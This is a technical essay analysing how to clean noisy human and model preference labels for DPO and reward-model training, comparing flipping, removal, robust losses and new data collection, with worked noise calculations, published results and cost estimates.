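q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

The Fisher information of a comparison measures how precisely it helps pin down Δ. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the squared rate at which q changes with Δ, divided by the variance q(1 − q). Since p changes at the rate p(1 − p),

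information = (1 − 2ε)² p²(1 − p)² / (q(1 − q))

With clean labels this is p(1 − p). For an even comparison, p and q are both one half, so a noisy label keeps (1 − 2ε)² of its clean value, or a quarter at a noise rate of 25%. *Provably Robust DPO* has the same factor in its sample-size bound, where training on noisy labels takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to guarantee the same performance.

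Clear comparisons lose even more information. If a careful annotator would pick the better response 95% of the time, a 25% noise rate leaves only about 6% of the information. With clean labels, a vote for the worse response is rare and therefore strong evidence about the size of the lead, but noise makes such votes common.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons between evenly matched responses, and 25% of the labels are wrong. Without any cleaning, these comparisons are worth as much as 25,000 correctly labeled ones. A detector that flags 60% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones would flag 15,000 wrong labels and 7,500 right ones.

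- Removing the flagged pairs leaves 77,500, of which 10,000 are wrong. The noise rate drops to 12.9%, and the corpus is worth about 42,700 clean pairs.
- Flipping them keeps all 100,000, but 17,500 are now wrong, 10,000 that the detector missed and 7,500 that it spoiled. The corpus is worth 42,250 clean pairs.

Both treatments help a lot, and by almost the same amount. Which one works better depends on the detector's precision, the share of flagged labels that are really wrong. In the table, the detector always finds 60% of the wrong labels, and only the number of false alarms varies.

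| Right labels flagged | Precision | Value after removal | Value after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91% | 48,290 | 59,290 |
| 5% | 80% | 46,170 | 52,560 |
| 10% | 67% | 42,660 | 42,250 |
| 20% | 50% | 35,710 | 25,000 |

Write P for the precision and k for the noise rate among the pairs that the detector leaves alone. As long as it flags only a small part of the corpus, flipping wins when

2P − 1 > (1 − 2k)/2

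With k at 12.9%, flipping is the better choice only if the detector's precision is above 69%, or slightly less when the flagged group is large, as it is here. Between 50% and that threshold, flipping improves the flagged labels, but they are still less accurate than the rest and lower the accuracy of the combined data.

Precision also depends on the share of labels in the corpus that are wrong. If only 10% are wrong, the same detector flags 6,000 wrong labels and 9,000 correct ones, a precision of 40%. The untreated corpus is equivalent to 64,000 clean pairs. Removing the flagged pairs raises this to about 69,800, and flipping their labels lowers it to about 54,800.

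This matches the majority-vote results quite well. On HH-RLHF, which by most accounts has the most doubtful labels, removal and flipping both gave large gains. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, removal helped Llama-3-8B a little, but flipping made it worse. The match could be partly luck, since Yeh and Li didn't measure how often their detectors were right, which they acknowledge they couldn't do without verified labels.

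The calculation assumes that mistakes are random and that every pair is equally useful, but neither is true in real corpora. If a detector's false alarms share a bias, such as one toward caution, flipping the flagged labels trains the model toward that bias, while removing the pairs only reduces the evidence against it. Under the formula, there is also no reason to drop a correctly labeled pair whose responses are both bad, although training on it may still harm a policy.

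### Why flipping worked for Skywork

When Liu and colleagues added flipped pairs from the 14 million that the Skywork pipeline had discarded, the average score of their 8-billion-parameter reward model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. One of the largest gains was on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, which tests whether attractive style misleads a reward model: accuracy rose from 86.5% to 93.5%.

They also had people check samples of the pairs that different filters would keep or flip.

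| Filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with flips |
|---|---|---|
| Two older Skywork reward models | 71% | 60% |
| Best reward model from the eight rounds | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold reward models together | 86% | 92% |

By the rule above, if a filter's kept labels are 86% correct, its precision must be above about 68% for flipping to beat removal. The Skywork filter's precision is 92%, far above that. For the two older models, whose kept labels are 71% correct, the threshold is about 60%. Their measured precision is almost exactly that, so flipping would gain nothing over removal. Yeh and Li's committee of six models includes a version of one of these older models. The committee may be more precise than one or two models, but probably not by enough to reach 92%.

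A second experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the same explanation. They added the discarded pairs, with their labels flipped, to both the guided and the unguided version of their eight-round test. With human guidance, the flipped pairs raised the average benchmark score in every round, by 3.0 to 5.2 points. Without it, they lowered the score in six of the eight rounds and never changed it by more than 0.8 points. After the last round, the guided version scored 83.0 with the flipped pairs and 79.0 without them, while the unguided version scored 74.5 with them and 74.2 without. Both versions used the same pool of pairs and the same benchmarks, so the quality of the flips is the most likely reason for the difference.

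The two studies also flipped different kinds of pairs. Liu and colleagues used a pipeline that favoured objective questions, and flipped pairs when people or model judges considered the rejected response better. A majority of reward models can flag a pair for a slight difference between two poor answers to a vague prompt, and Yeh and Li found many such pairs in HelpSteer2.

Whether to flip or remove a pair also depends on the kind of model being trained. A reward model only has to rank responses, so a pair with two bad responses can still teach it which is worse. Yeh and Li's policies first learned to imitate the chosen responses. If both responses help with a burglary, flipping the label trains the policy to imitate the other bad response, while removing the pair keeps it from imitating either. Melikidze and colleagues had already shown that data that make a good policy can make a poor reward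 model, so flips that improve reward-model benchmark scores won't necessarily improve a policy.

Liu and colleagues' results also don't separate the value of the flips from the value of more data, although uncleaned pairs had hardly helped in their earlier tests. A fairer comparison would have added the same number of newly verified pairs.

### Changing the loss instead of the labels

A developer can also leave the data unchanged and adjust how strongly each pair affects training. Ordinary DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−g), where g = r̂(x,y_c) − r̂(x,y_r) is the policy's implicit-reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses.

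Conservative DPO uses label smoothing, which treats every label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong. Write L for the DPO loss on the recorded label and L′ for the loss with the label swapped:

conservative loss = (1 − ε)L + εL′

Its pull on a pair is σ(−g) − ε. The robust version in *Provably Robust DPO*, called rDPO, changes the sign of the second term and rescales the result:

rDPO loss = ((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

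The pull is now σ(−g) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which is stronger than in ordinary DPO. Neither method singles out suspect pairs, because each changes the pull of every pair by its own constant amount, one weakening it and the other strengthening it.

Hölder-DPO, by Fujisawa et al., does treat suspect pairs differently. In their analysis, a pair's influence on the trained policy is proportional to

σ(g)^γ · σ(−g)

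where γ is a setting that they usually fix at 2. The first factor shrinks towards zero when the policy strongly contradicts the label. The table compares the four methods for an assumed noise rate of 25%. The last column is on a different scale, so only the differences within it matter.

| Gap g | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | rDPO | Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (policy contradicts the label) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.45 | 0.002 |
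| 0 (no preference) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| +3 (policy agrees with the label) | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.55 | 0.043 |

It may seem odd that rDPO pulls hardest on the labels that are most likely to be wrong. But its correction works on the average over many pairs. Take a group of similar pairs in which the better response leads by Δ and 25% of the labels are wrong. The correct labels pull the lead up with a strength of σ(−Δ) + 0.5 each, and the wrong ones pull it down with σ(Δ) + 0.5. The average is

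0.75(σ(−Δ) + 0.5) − 0.25(σ(Δ) + 0.5) = σ(−Δ)

which is exactly the pull of ordinary DPO on clean labels. The same sum for ordinary DPO on the noisy labels gives σ(−Δ) − 0.25, so the lead stops growing at 1.1 points. For conservative DPO it gives σ(−Δ) − 0.375, and the lead stops at 0.5. Label smoothing therefore makes the policy even less confident than the noise already does.

An experiment with film reviews produced the predicted order. *Provably Robust DPO* reports training GPT-2-large on 10,000 pairs to write positive reviews, with 40% of the labels flipped at random and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. Ordinary DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. When the same three losses were used to train a reward model for PPO, the robust loss was again the best at 0.94, but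 label smoothing (0.87) did better than the ordinary loss (0.78).

### Robust losses on real labels

Real labels fit this model less well. The correction in rDPO needs the noise rate and assumes that every pair has the same chance of being wrong. *Provably Robust DPO* also reports better results for rDPO than for ordinary or conservative DPO on HH-RLHF, judged by how often a policy's response beats the chosen response in the corpus. But in Yeh and Li's benchmark, rDPO did worse than ordinary DPO on all four uncleaned corpora.

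| Training | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, no cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| rDPO, no cleaning | 4.240 | 3.656 | 4.900 | 5.811 |
| rDPO, majority-vote pairs removed | 5.390 | 3.789 | 6.036 | 6.155 |

Yeh and Li list a single learning rate and a single β for all algorithms, and these may suit ordinary DPO better than rDPO. But if rDPO had already undone the effect of the wrong labels, removing them should have made little difference. Removal helped rDPO about as much as it helped ordinary DPO on three of the four corpora, and about half as much on the fourth, PKU-SafeRLHF.

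Another way to find doubtful labels is by perplexity, which PerpCorrect (2024) uses to correct preference data. As Fujisawa et al. point out, this kind of filtering needs a validation set with clean labels. Public corpora don't come with one, so a developer would first have to verify some pairs by hand. Yeh and Li's difficulty gap also uses perplexity and needs no clean labels, but it identifies easy responses rather than wrong labels. Flipping the pairs it flagged lowered the reward on all four corpora.

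Hölder-DPO needs no such set. It assumes that a policy trained on clean data would give flipped labels a very low probability. Pairs whose labels the policy strongly contradicts lose nearly all their influence on training, so the policy should come close to one trained on only the clean part of the corpus. Fujisawa et al. then flag as many pairs as they estimate to be mislabeled, starting with those least likely to be clean.

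On Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF with artificially flipped labels, this method detected the flips almost perfectly. But GPT-4 wrote the better responses in Golden HH, so a policy may detect flipped labels from GPT-4's style. The film reviews were a harder test because a single model wrote both responses. With 40% of the labels flipped and γ at 2, the method estimated that 24% were flipped, and 93% of the pairs it flagged were real flips. With γ at 8, the estimate rose to 44% and the precision fell to 79%. Either precision would be high enough to justify flipping by the rule above.

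On multilingual conversations, again with 40% of labels flipped, Hölder-DPO beat ordinary DPO with both base models. With the 8-billion-parameter model, its responses won 63.1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 58.0% for ordinary DPO and 57.4% for rDPO. rDPO's large advantage on film reviews didn't appear here, even though the flips were still random.

To test the method on real noise, Fujisawa et al. trained Phi-2 on HH-RLHF without flipping any labels. They estimated a noise rate of about 25%, close to the other estimates for this corpus. That figure is uncertain because, on the film reviews, the estimate levelled off once the true rate passed 20% and depended heavily on γ.

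Many of the flagged pairs weren't simple mistakes. Fujisawa et al. looked at examples with prompts that a model should refuse and found that both responses often gave the requested information anyway, which made the rankings inconsistent.

Removing the flagged pairs improved the results of every training method, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. Removing suspect pairs therefore worked better here than giving them less weight, even though Hölder-DPO had also identified which pairs to remove. This may be because Hölder-DPO also reduces the influence of correct labels that the policy hasn't yet learned, while ordinary DPO can learn from every remaining pair.

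Afzali and colleagues found the opposite on HH-RLHF, where weighting relabeled pairs by confidence beat keeping only the most confident 30%. But that cutoff discarded many labels that were probably right, so weighting could recover a lot of useful data.

In the worked example, there is much less to recover. It would be best to flip the 22,500 flagged pairs and give each a little under half the weight of an ordinary pair. The corpus would then be worth about 45,200 clean pairs, compared with 42,700 after removal. To gain the extra 2,500, a developer would have to measure the detector's precision by checking a sample of labels by hand.

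## Does cleaning old comparisons beat adding new ones?

Cleaning public preference pairs has improved reward models more than adding more public pairs with their original labels. It is less clear whether cleaning also beats paying for new comparisons. A fair test would start from one corpus, spend the same amount on each option and train the same model separately on each resulting dataset.

Liu and colleagues come closest to running this test. They trained reward models on a small starting set and on growing amounts of added data, with and without cleaning, but the added pairs came from existing public corpora. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) filtered five corpora into one smaller mixture and then put some pairs back, so they also have a result for each step. Other studies allow only an indirect comparison. Yeh and Li compare cleaned and uncleaned data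 but never add pairs, while Melikidze and colleagues compare new pairs with uncleaned old ones.

### Adding public pairs, cleaned and uncleaned

The Skywork pipeline starts from 80,000 pairs and adds up to a million more over eight rounds. Liu and colleagues also report scores for the starting pairs alone, so we can separate the effects of cleaning and adding. The table gives the reward model's average benchmark score.

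| Labels | Starting pairs only | With eight rounds of added pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Suspect pairs removed | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Suspect pairs removed, discarded pairs flipped and put back | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding uncleaned pairs gained 2.2 points. Removing suspect pairs from the starting set gained 1.0 point, and flipping the discarded pairs as well raised the gain to 3.0. Fully cleaning 80,000 pairs therefore did slightly better than adding up to twelve times as many uncleaned ones. The 0.8-point difference is too small to rely on, because the uncleaned version's score changed by as much as 1.5 points from one round to the next.

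Cleaning and adding pairs together gained 9.0 points with removal and 13.0 with flipping, far more than the sum of the separate gains. The added pairs helped little until someone had checked them. Cleaning and adding are therefore only partly alternatives for a developer with access to a large pool of public pairs.

Liu and colleagues extended the test with an early version of their corpus that contained 16 million pairs. A reward model trained on another 12 million uncleaned pairs did no better than the starting model. The model trained on uncleaned data had reached 72.2 after the eight rounds, so the extra pairs apparently lowered its score by a point or two. With cleaning, the score kept rising, and the largest gains came at this stage, when the pipeline added the most data.

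Conflicting preferences may be part of the explanation, along with mislabeled pairs. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues noticed that reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues, such as text format. Two people who disagree about style can both label correctly and still give the model nothing consistent to learn except formatting. Liu and colleagues cite a related result from *WorldPM* (2025), a scaling study of preference models, which found that more data helped on objective questions but not on subjective ones.

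Adding the 12 million pairs also reduced the starting set to less than 1% of the combined data. If the starting pairs had better labels or were more like the benchmarks, they would have had much less influence on training after the addition. Giving them extra weight might have preserved their benefit, but the experiment doesn't include such a run.

In one training run on the cleaned 16 million pairs, an 8-billion-parameter reward model outperformed the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters, after only about 290,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that quality matters more than volume. But the two models also differ in base model and training recipe, and the experiment did not include a comparison run on 290,000 uncleaned pairs.

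### Does combining every public corpus help?

Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public corpora and another on all of them combined, without cleaning the data. The table shows some of the results.

| Training data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Best single corpus, a mixture made for the OLMo 2 model | 69.4 |
| All corpora combined | 68.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 68.8 |
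| A mixture of 700,000 pairs from eight sources | 68.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | 63.6 |
| Harmlessness and red-team pairs from HH-RLHF | 44.8 |

The combined data did half a point worse than the best single corpus and no better than UltraFeedback, which is a small fraction of its size. That deficit means little, since the best of 39 results is usually partly luck and only two corpora beat the combination. The lack of any visible gain from so much additional data matters more.

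The combination also contains less new material than the number of corpora suggests, because several of them are mixtures that include data from one another. Djuhera and colleagues found substantial overlap between UltraFeedback and TuluDPO, the preference mixture behind the Tulu 3 models. Corpora with different aims may also cancel each other out. The HH-RLHF pairs in the last row reward caution, and a model trained only on them scored below 50% on several benchmarks. The HH-RLHF labels may be sensible for their original purpose and still conflict with those in the other corpora.

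A release of 100,000 human comparisons from a public chatbot-comparison site averaged only 61.7, but it had the highest score, 69.4, on a benchmark built from the same site's comparisons. The combined data scored 65.5 on that benchmark. Developers who want a model to match one group of users may gain more from that group's comparisons than from cleaning or enlarging a general corpus.

All these additions were existing public data, and a language model had written the prompt or a response in over 99% of it. The uncleaned pairs didn't help, which is strong evidence against downloading another corpus and adding it unchecked, but much weaker evidence against commissioning comparisons for a specific purpose.

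### How many new pairs is cleaning worth?

Under the (1 − 2ε)² rule, an even comparison is worth 0.25 of a clean one at a 25% noise rate and 0.64 at 10%. Cutting the noise rate of 100,000 even comparisons from 25% to 10% would therefore raise their value from 25,000 clean pairs to 64,000. Gaining the same 39,000 by adding data would take 156,000 new pairs with 25% noise.

More generally, if cleaning cuts the noise rate of N pairs from ε₀ to ε₁, and new pairs have a noise rate of ε_new, the gain from cleaning equals that from

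N × ((1 − 2ε₁)² − (1 − 2ε₀)²) / (1 − 2ε_new)²

new pairs. The table applies this to a corpus of 100,000.

| Noise rate before cleaning | Noise rate after | Equivalent number of new pairs, as noisy as the old corpus | Equivalent number of new pairs, as accurate as the cleaned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 525,000 | 84,000 |
| 25% | 10% | 156,000 | 61,000 |
| 10% | 5% | 27,000 | 21,000 |
| 5% | 0% | 23,000 | 19,000 |

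Cleaning is most valuable when the corpus is very noisy and new pairs would be just as noisy. Its benefit is limited, because cleaning 100,000 pairs can at best produce 100,000 clean pairs, while a developer can keep adding new ones.

The gain from relabeling also depends on the judge's accuracy. Relabeling every pair with a judge that is right 90% of the time would cut the noise rate to 10%, and each pair would gain 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39 of a clean pair. Labeling a new pair with the same judge would gain more, 0.64, because the old pair was already worth 0.25. With a judge that is right 75% of the time, relabeling would gain nothing, while a new pair would still add a quarter of a clean one.

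If every judgment costs the same, cleaning can match adding new pairs only by concentrating on bad labels. The detector in the earlier worked example does this well. Removing the pairs it flags helps as much as adding 71,000 new pairs at the old noise rate, and nobody has to read any responses.

### What the calculation leaves out

The 12 million pairs in the Skywork experiment helped less than the rule predicts. Even with 25% noise, they would have been worth three million clean pairs under the rule. But the rule accounts only for random mistakes, and adding pairs doesn't average out mistakes that follow a pattern.

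Suppose chance errors in a learned score gap have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and a habit shared by the labelers, such as favouring confident answers, shifts the gap by 0.3 points. The mean squared error is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. Collecting four times as many pairs from the same labelers would halve the standard deviation but leave the shift unchanged, reducing the mean squared error to 0.10. Correcting the habit without adding any pairs would reduce it to 0.04. But relabeling by a model judge or new labelers with the same habit would not remove the shift.

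The rule also doesn't cover tasks that are missing from the corpus. Djuhera and colleagues trained a Llama model with DPO on Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programming questions. Its score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 57.9% to 70.7%, compared with 61.6% after training on UltraFeedback. Relabeling a corpus that has no programming questions will not make it teach programming. New pairs can also lower performance on other tasks. The same training reduced the model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 55.0% to 45.1%.

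Cleaning also cannot update the responses in an old corpus. As a policy improves, its answers become unlike those of the older models in the corpus, and a reward model trained on that corpus may score them inaccurately even if every old label is right. While training Llama 2 in 2023, Meta's developers dealt with this by collecting human comparisons in weekly batches, using responses from the newest version of the policy. Afzali and colleagues later had the same problem with their small annotator.

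Fresh responses aren't always better, however. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Zephyr learned more from UltraFeedback's responses than from its own. The policy's own responses are most useful when they include good answers.

### New pairs for old prompts

Melikidze and colleagues tested new comparisons most directly, with the corpora they built from UltraFeedback's prompts. For each prompt, a selection method picked two of the responses from 30 models, and a model judge scored both to decide which was better. Each new corpus has one pair per prompt, so it is about the same size as the original.

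Most of the methods use a reward model that estimates how good a response is and how uncertain that estimate is. They train this model on the pairs judged so far, then use it to choose the next batch. The two methods that Melikidze and colleagues introduce are designed to select pairs whose responses differ greatly in quality.

- **Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS)** draws random scores for the 30 responses, with more spread where the reward model is less certain. It picks the response with the highest score from one draw and the one with the lowest score from another.
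- **DeltaUCB** gives one response the most favourable score that the uncertainty allows and the other the least favourable. It picks the pair in which the first response would then be most likely to win.

The table shows the gain over the starting model after training on each corpus. The policy figure averages four benchmarks, and the reward-model figure comes from RewardBench 2. Both use a scale from 0 to 1.

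| Pairs for the UltraFeedback prompts | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 0.037 | 0.295 |
| New, chosen at random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| New, outcome most uncertain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| New, best against worst after judging all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| New, DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| New, DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues estimate that differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models could be chance. By that standard, random new pairs were barely better than the original ones for the policy and no better for the reward model, even though newer models had written the responses. The gain came from choosing which responses to compare. DRTS improved the policy more than three times as much as the original pairs did, but its advantage for the reward model could be chance. DeltaUCB was clearly better on both.

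The policy gains were uneven across benchmarks. Nearly nine tenths of DRTS's lead over the original pairs came from AlpacaEval 2, which uses a model judge, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. On grade-school mathematics, DRTS gained 0.055, compared with 0.039 for the original pairs. A developer who mainly wants better mathematics would see a much smaller advantage from DRTS than the average across benchmarks.

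Selecting the most uncertain comparisons gave one of the smallest policy gains, which is surprising if comparisons between closely matched responses carry the most information. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that a wide quality gap gives a less noisy signal because a judge is less likely to pick the wrong response when one is much worse. If so, selecting wide-gap pairs works partly by avoiding doubtful labels that cleaning would have to remove. For reward models, the most uncertain comparisons did as well as the original pairs.

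Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen with DRTS or DeltaUCB beat those trained on all of the roughly 60,000 original pairs. Reward models benefited less and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on a full set chosen without these methods.

Yeh and Li's results suggest that cleaning the original UltraFeedback pairs would not have closed the gap. Their best method, majority vote with removal, barely changed the average reward on UltraFeedback. Well-chosen new pairs had a large effect, but those gains were measured on benchmarks that use a different scale from the reward, so the numbers aren't comparable.

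New comparisons don't always beat carefully curated ones, especially for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment with prompts from the earlier 80,000-pair Skywork set, whose makers chose its pairs for training reward models. The new pairs still produced better policies, but the original pairs produced better reward models. The same was true when they combined the Skywork and UltraFeedback prompts. With the 272,000 prompts of the Tulu 3 mixture, the new pairs produced better policies and better reward models.

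### Choosing what to label before paying for labels

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, make a theoretical case for this approach. They argue that human labels often cost much more than responses, so a developer should generate many responses and have people compare only the most informative pairs. For a policy trained with DPO on n comparisons, they prove upper and lower bounds on how far it falls short of the best possible policy. Up to constants, both bounds equal

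tr(I Σ⁺) / n

The matrix I measures how strongly each direction of change in the model's parameters affects the policy. Σ measures how well the chosen comparisons reveal each of those directions, and Σ⁺ is its inverse, ignoring directions that no comparison can reveal. The trace, tr, adds up the resulting errors. The shortfall shrinks when more labels increase n or when a better choice of pairs reduces the trace. Halving the trace reduces the shortfall as much as doubling the number of labels.

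The exact formula depends on the best policy, which nobody knows before collecting the labels, so Han and colleagues use the starting model in its place. In one test, they generated eight responses to each of 175 film-review prompts and labeled one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. The pairs chosen with the formula gave a better balance between reward and drift from the starting model than arbitrary pairs did.

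They also applied the formula to HH-RLHF, choosing 80,400 or 96,480 of its 160,800 training pairs. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the resulting policies beat those trained on arbitrary subsets of the same size. This doesn't test adding new comparisons, because every pair already had a label, but it does control for size, which Yeh and Li's cleaning experiments don't. It also shows that one subset can train a better policy than another of the same size even if nobody has checked its labels.

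The bounds assume that labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy can represent the best solution. They don't cover labelers with a shared bias. In their language model experiments, Han and colleagues compare their method with arbitrary selection, not with the wide-gap selection that did well for Melikidze and colleagues, so it isn't clear whether a developer should use Han's method or wide-gap selection.

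### A smaller mixture from five corpora

Djuhera and colleagues tried to build a better corpus from existing pairs by combining parts of TuluDPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, Code-Preference-Pairs and ORPO, a general-purpose mixture. They used a language model to grade the quality and difficulty of each prompt, and a public reward model to score both responses. In every corpus except Code-Preference-Pairs, the reward model's scores matched only 70% to 80% of the labels.

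The first mixture, UltraMix-170k, keeps a pair only if its prompt is good or excellent and not very easy, and the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. The chosen response must also score above the lowest quarter for its corpus, or in the top fifth for Code-Preference-Pairs. Dropping duplicates left 170,000 pairs, compared with about 272,000 in TuluDPO, the best of the five corpora.

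This mixture did well on average, but its programming and instruction-following scores fell. Djuhera and colleagues suspected the filter had been too strict. They added back 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs whose labels the reward model supported, then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high rewards but prompts of only average quality. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks after DPO.

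| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO, about 272,000 pairs | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix-170k | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix-187k | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix-190k | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final mixture is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, but models trained on it scored higher than those trained on TuluDPO, by 2.1 points for Llama and 2.5 points for Qwen. Djuhera and colleagues also tried six other models, and all of them did better with the final mixture, by 1.1 to 1.9 points.

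Most of the gain came from restoring 20,000 discarded pairs. Across all eight models, replacing TuluDPO with the first mixture raised the average score by only 0.2 points, and two models got worse. Restoring the pairs raised the average by another 1.4 points and improved every model. Filtering by quality alone had kept TuluDPO's performance with far fewer pairs, but it had also removed useful examples of important tasks.

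The restored pairs aren't a clean example of adding new data, since they came from the same five corpora and most had passed the same label check. Djuhera and colleagues also chose them after seeing which benchmarks the first mixture did badly on, then reported the gain on those benchmarks. Results from the other six models help show whether the gain depends on the base model, but they come from the same benchmarks.

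The last step may also have changed more than 3,000 pairs. Djuhera and colleagues report that information-seeking pairs rose from 33.4% of the 187,000-pair mixture to 38.7% of the 190,000-pair one. If these are shares of the whole mixture, the number of such pairs grew by about 11,000. The percentages may have been calculated differently, but until someone checks, it is hard to attribute this step's gain of 0.4 to 0.7 points to 3,000 pairs.

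### What does each option cost?

Automatic cleaning is cheap. Judging HH-RLHF with GPT-4o cost Yeh and Li $350, which would buy between 500 and 3,500 human checks at the prices Liu and colleagues report. A committee of public reward models took less than six hours on four H200 graphics processors, which would cost under $100 at an assumed rental price of $4 per processor-hour. Cleaning HH-RLHF with the committee also produced a much better policy than cleaning it with GPT-4o.

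Liu and colleagues estimate that each human-checked pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70 and took between ten seconds and five minutes. If their weekly pace produced 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total, the human work on the Skywork corpus cost between $8,000 and $84,000. Some of the annotators were authors who worked without pay, so a company that paid every annotator might spend more.

Labeling a new human comparison should cost about as much as relabeling an old one, because both need the same reading and fact-checking. The developer also has to pay for the new responses. One pair takes only two, but wide-gap selection needs many more. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 models answer every prompt, so their 10,000 selected pairs required 300,000 responses. Liu and colleagues also tried writing new responses for the prompts they had collected, but gave up because it would not scale within their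 budget. For a few thousand carefully labeled pairs, the labels will probably still be the main expense.

Liu and colleagues offer a sample budget of $50,000 for matching the earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model. They assume $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a model label guided by human examples, and $0.01 for an automatic check. They would spend $25,000 on 50,000 human labels and divide the rest between 500,000 guided model labels and several million automatic checks. But the guided labels would use up the remaining $25,000. Even if "several million" means only three million, the automatic checks would cost another $30,000, bringing the total to $80,000.

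### One budget spent both ways

Suppose a developer has 100,000 even comparisons, a quarter of them wrongly labeled, and $11,250 for human work. That pays for 22,500 judgments at $0.50 each, and we assume for now that they are all correct. The committee, the same detector as before, flags 15,000 wrong labels and 7,500 right ones. The last column applies the (1 − 2ε)² rule to the whole corpus.

| Use of the money | Pairs | Wrong labels | Value in clean pairs |
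|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| People recheck random old pairs | 100,000 | 19,375 | 37,500 |
| Remove flagged pairs, pay nobody | 77,500 | 10,000 | 42,700 |
| Add 22,500 new pairs, clean nothing | 122,500 | 25,000 | 42,900 |
| People recheck the flagged pairs | 100,000 | 10,000 | 64,000 |
| Remove flagged pairs, add 22,500 new ones | 100,000 | 10,000 | 64,000 |

Automatic removal costs under $100 and helps about as much as spending the entire $11,250 on new pairs without cleaning. Rechecking old pairs at random is the worst use of the money, because three quarters of the labels were already right. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that human labels on random pairs barely improved a reward model.

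After the automatic step, having people recheck the discarded pairs is as good under the rule as having them label new ones, because either adds 22,500 correctly labeled pairs to the corpus. The choice then depends on factors the rule leaves out, since rechecking avoids generating new responses, while new pairs can cover missing tasks and use responses from the current policy.

People will also make more mistakes on flagged pairs than on new pairs with a wide quality gap, because a committee flags many pairs for having close responses or a vague prompt. If people label 80% of the flagged pairs and 90% of the new ones correctly, rechecking brings the corpus to about 50,400 clean pairs, while adding new ones brings it to about 57,000. About 12,200 new pairs would match the result of rechecking, so the responses could cost up to about $0.42 a pair, on top of the $0.50 label, before rechecking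 became the better buy.

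## How far can the measured gains be trusted?

Removing majority-vote pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF produced gains too large to be explained by most of the suspected flaws in how researchers measured them. Many smaller gains could be due to chance, or rest on a win-tie rate that can exceed 50% even when nothing has improved. The main studies also didn't test whether cleaning removes minority opinions, and their measures could easily show that loss as an improvement.

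### Why a win-tie rate above 50% proves little

Suppose two equally good policies tie on a share t of the prompts and split the rest evenly. Each then has a win-tie rate of

W = t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2

When ties count as wins, two evenly matched policies that tie on 30% of prompts each score 65%. With a tie rate of t, a cleaned policy wins more often than it loses only if its win rate W exceeds (1 + t)/2, but Yeh and Li report W without t. Their judge, GPT-4o, gives both responses a whole-number score from 1 to 10, then scores them again in reverse order, and they compare the averages. Similar responses can easily tie on such a coarse scale.

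On UltraFeedback, the policies trained on the 13 cleaned versions in the benchmark all have win-tie rates above 50%, with an average of 64%. But 10 of them earned a lower average reward than the policy trained on the original corpus. Win-tie rates count ties as well as wins, so if about 29% of GPT-4o's comparisons were ties, an average of 64% would mean no improvement.

The win-tie rate and the reward also disagree on the other corpora. Across all 52 combinations of method and corpus, the win-tie rate was above 50% in 45 combinations, but the reward rose in only 22.

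The rates do contain some information. Of the 22 results at 65% or higher, 16 came with a higher reward, compared with 6 of the 30 results below 65%. So a rate of 75% is encouraging, while 55% probably isn't. But the 65% cutoff was chosen after seeing the results, so it will look better here than it would on new data. Counting each tie as half a win would remove the problem, because equal policies would then score 50%.

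### How much could be chance?

Yeh and Li computed each win-tie rate from 200 prompts. The 95% sampling error for a rate of 65% is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 6.6 percentage points

The 13 rates on UltraFeedback range from 58% to 69%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If every method had the same true rate, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, or somewhat less if all the comparisons used the same prompts. These rates therefore can't show which method worked best on UltraFeedback.

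Yeh and Li used only 200 prompts because of the judge's cost. But at the price they report for cleaning with GPT-4o, judging 2,000 prompts in both orders would cost less than $9 per policy and cut the error to about two points.

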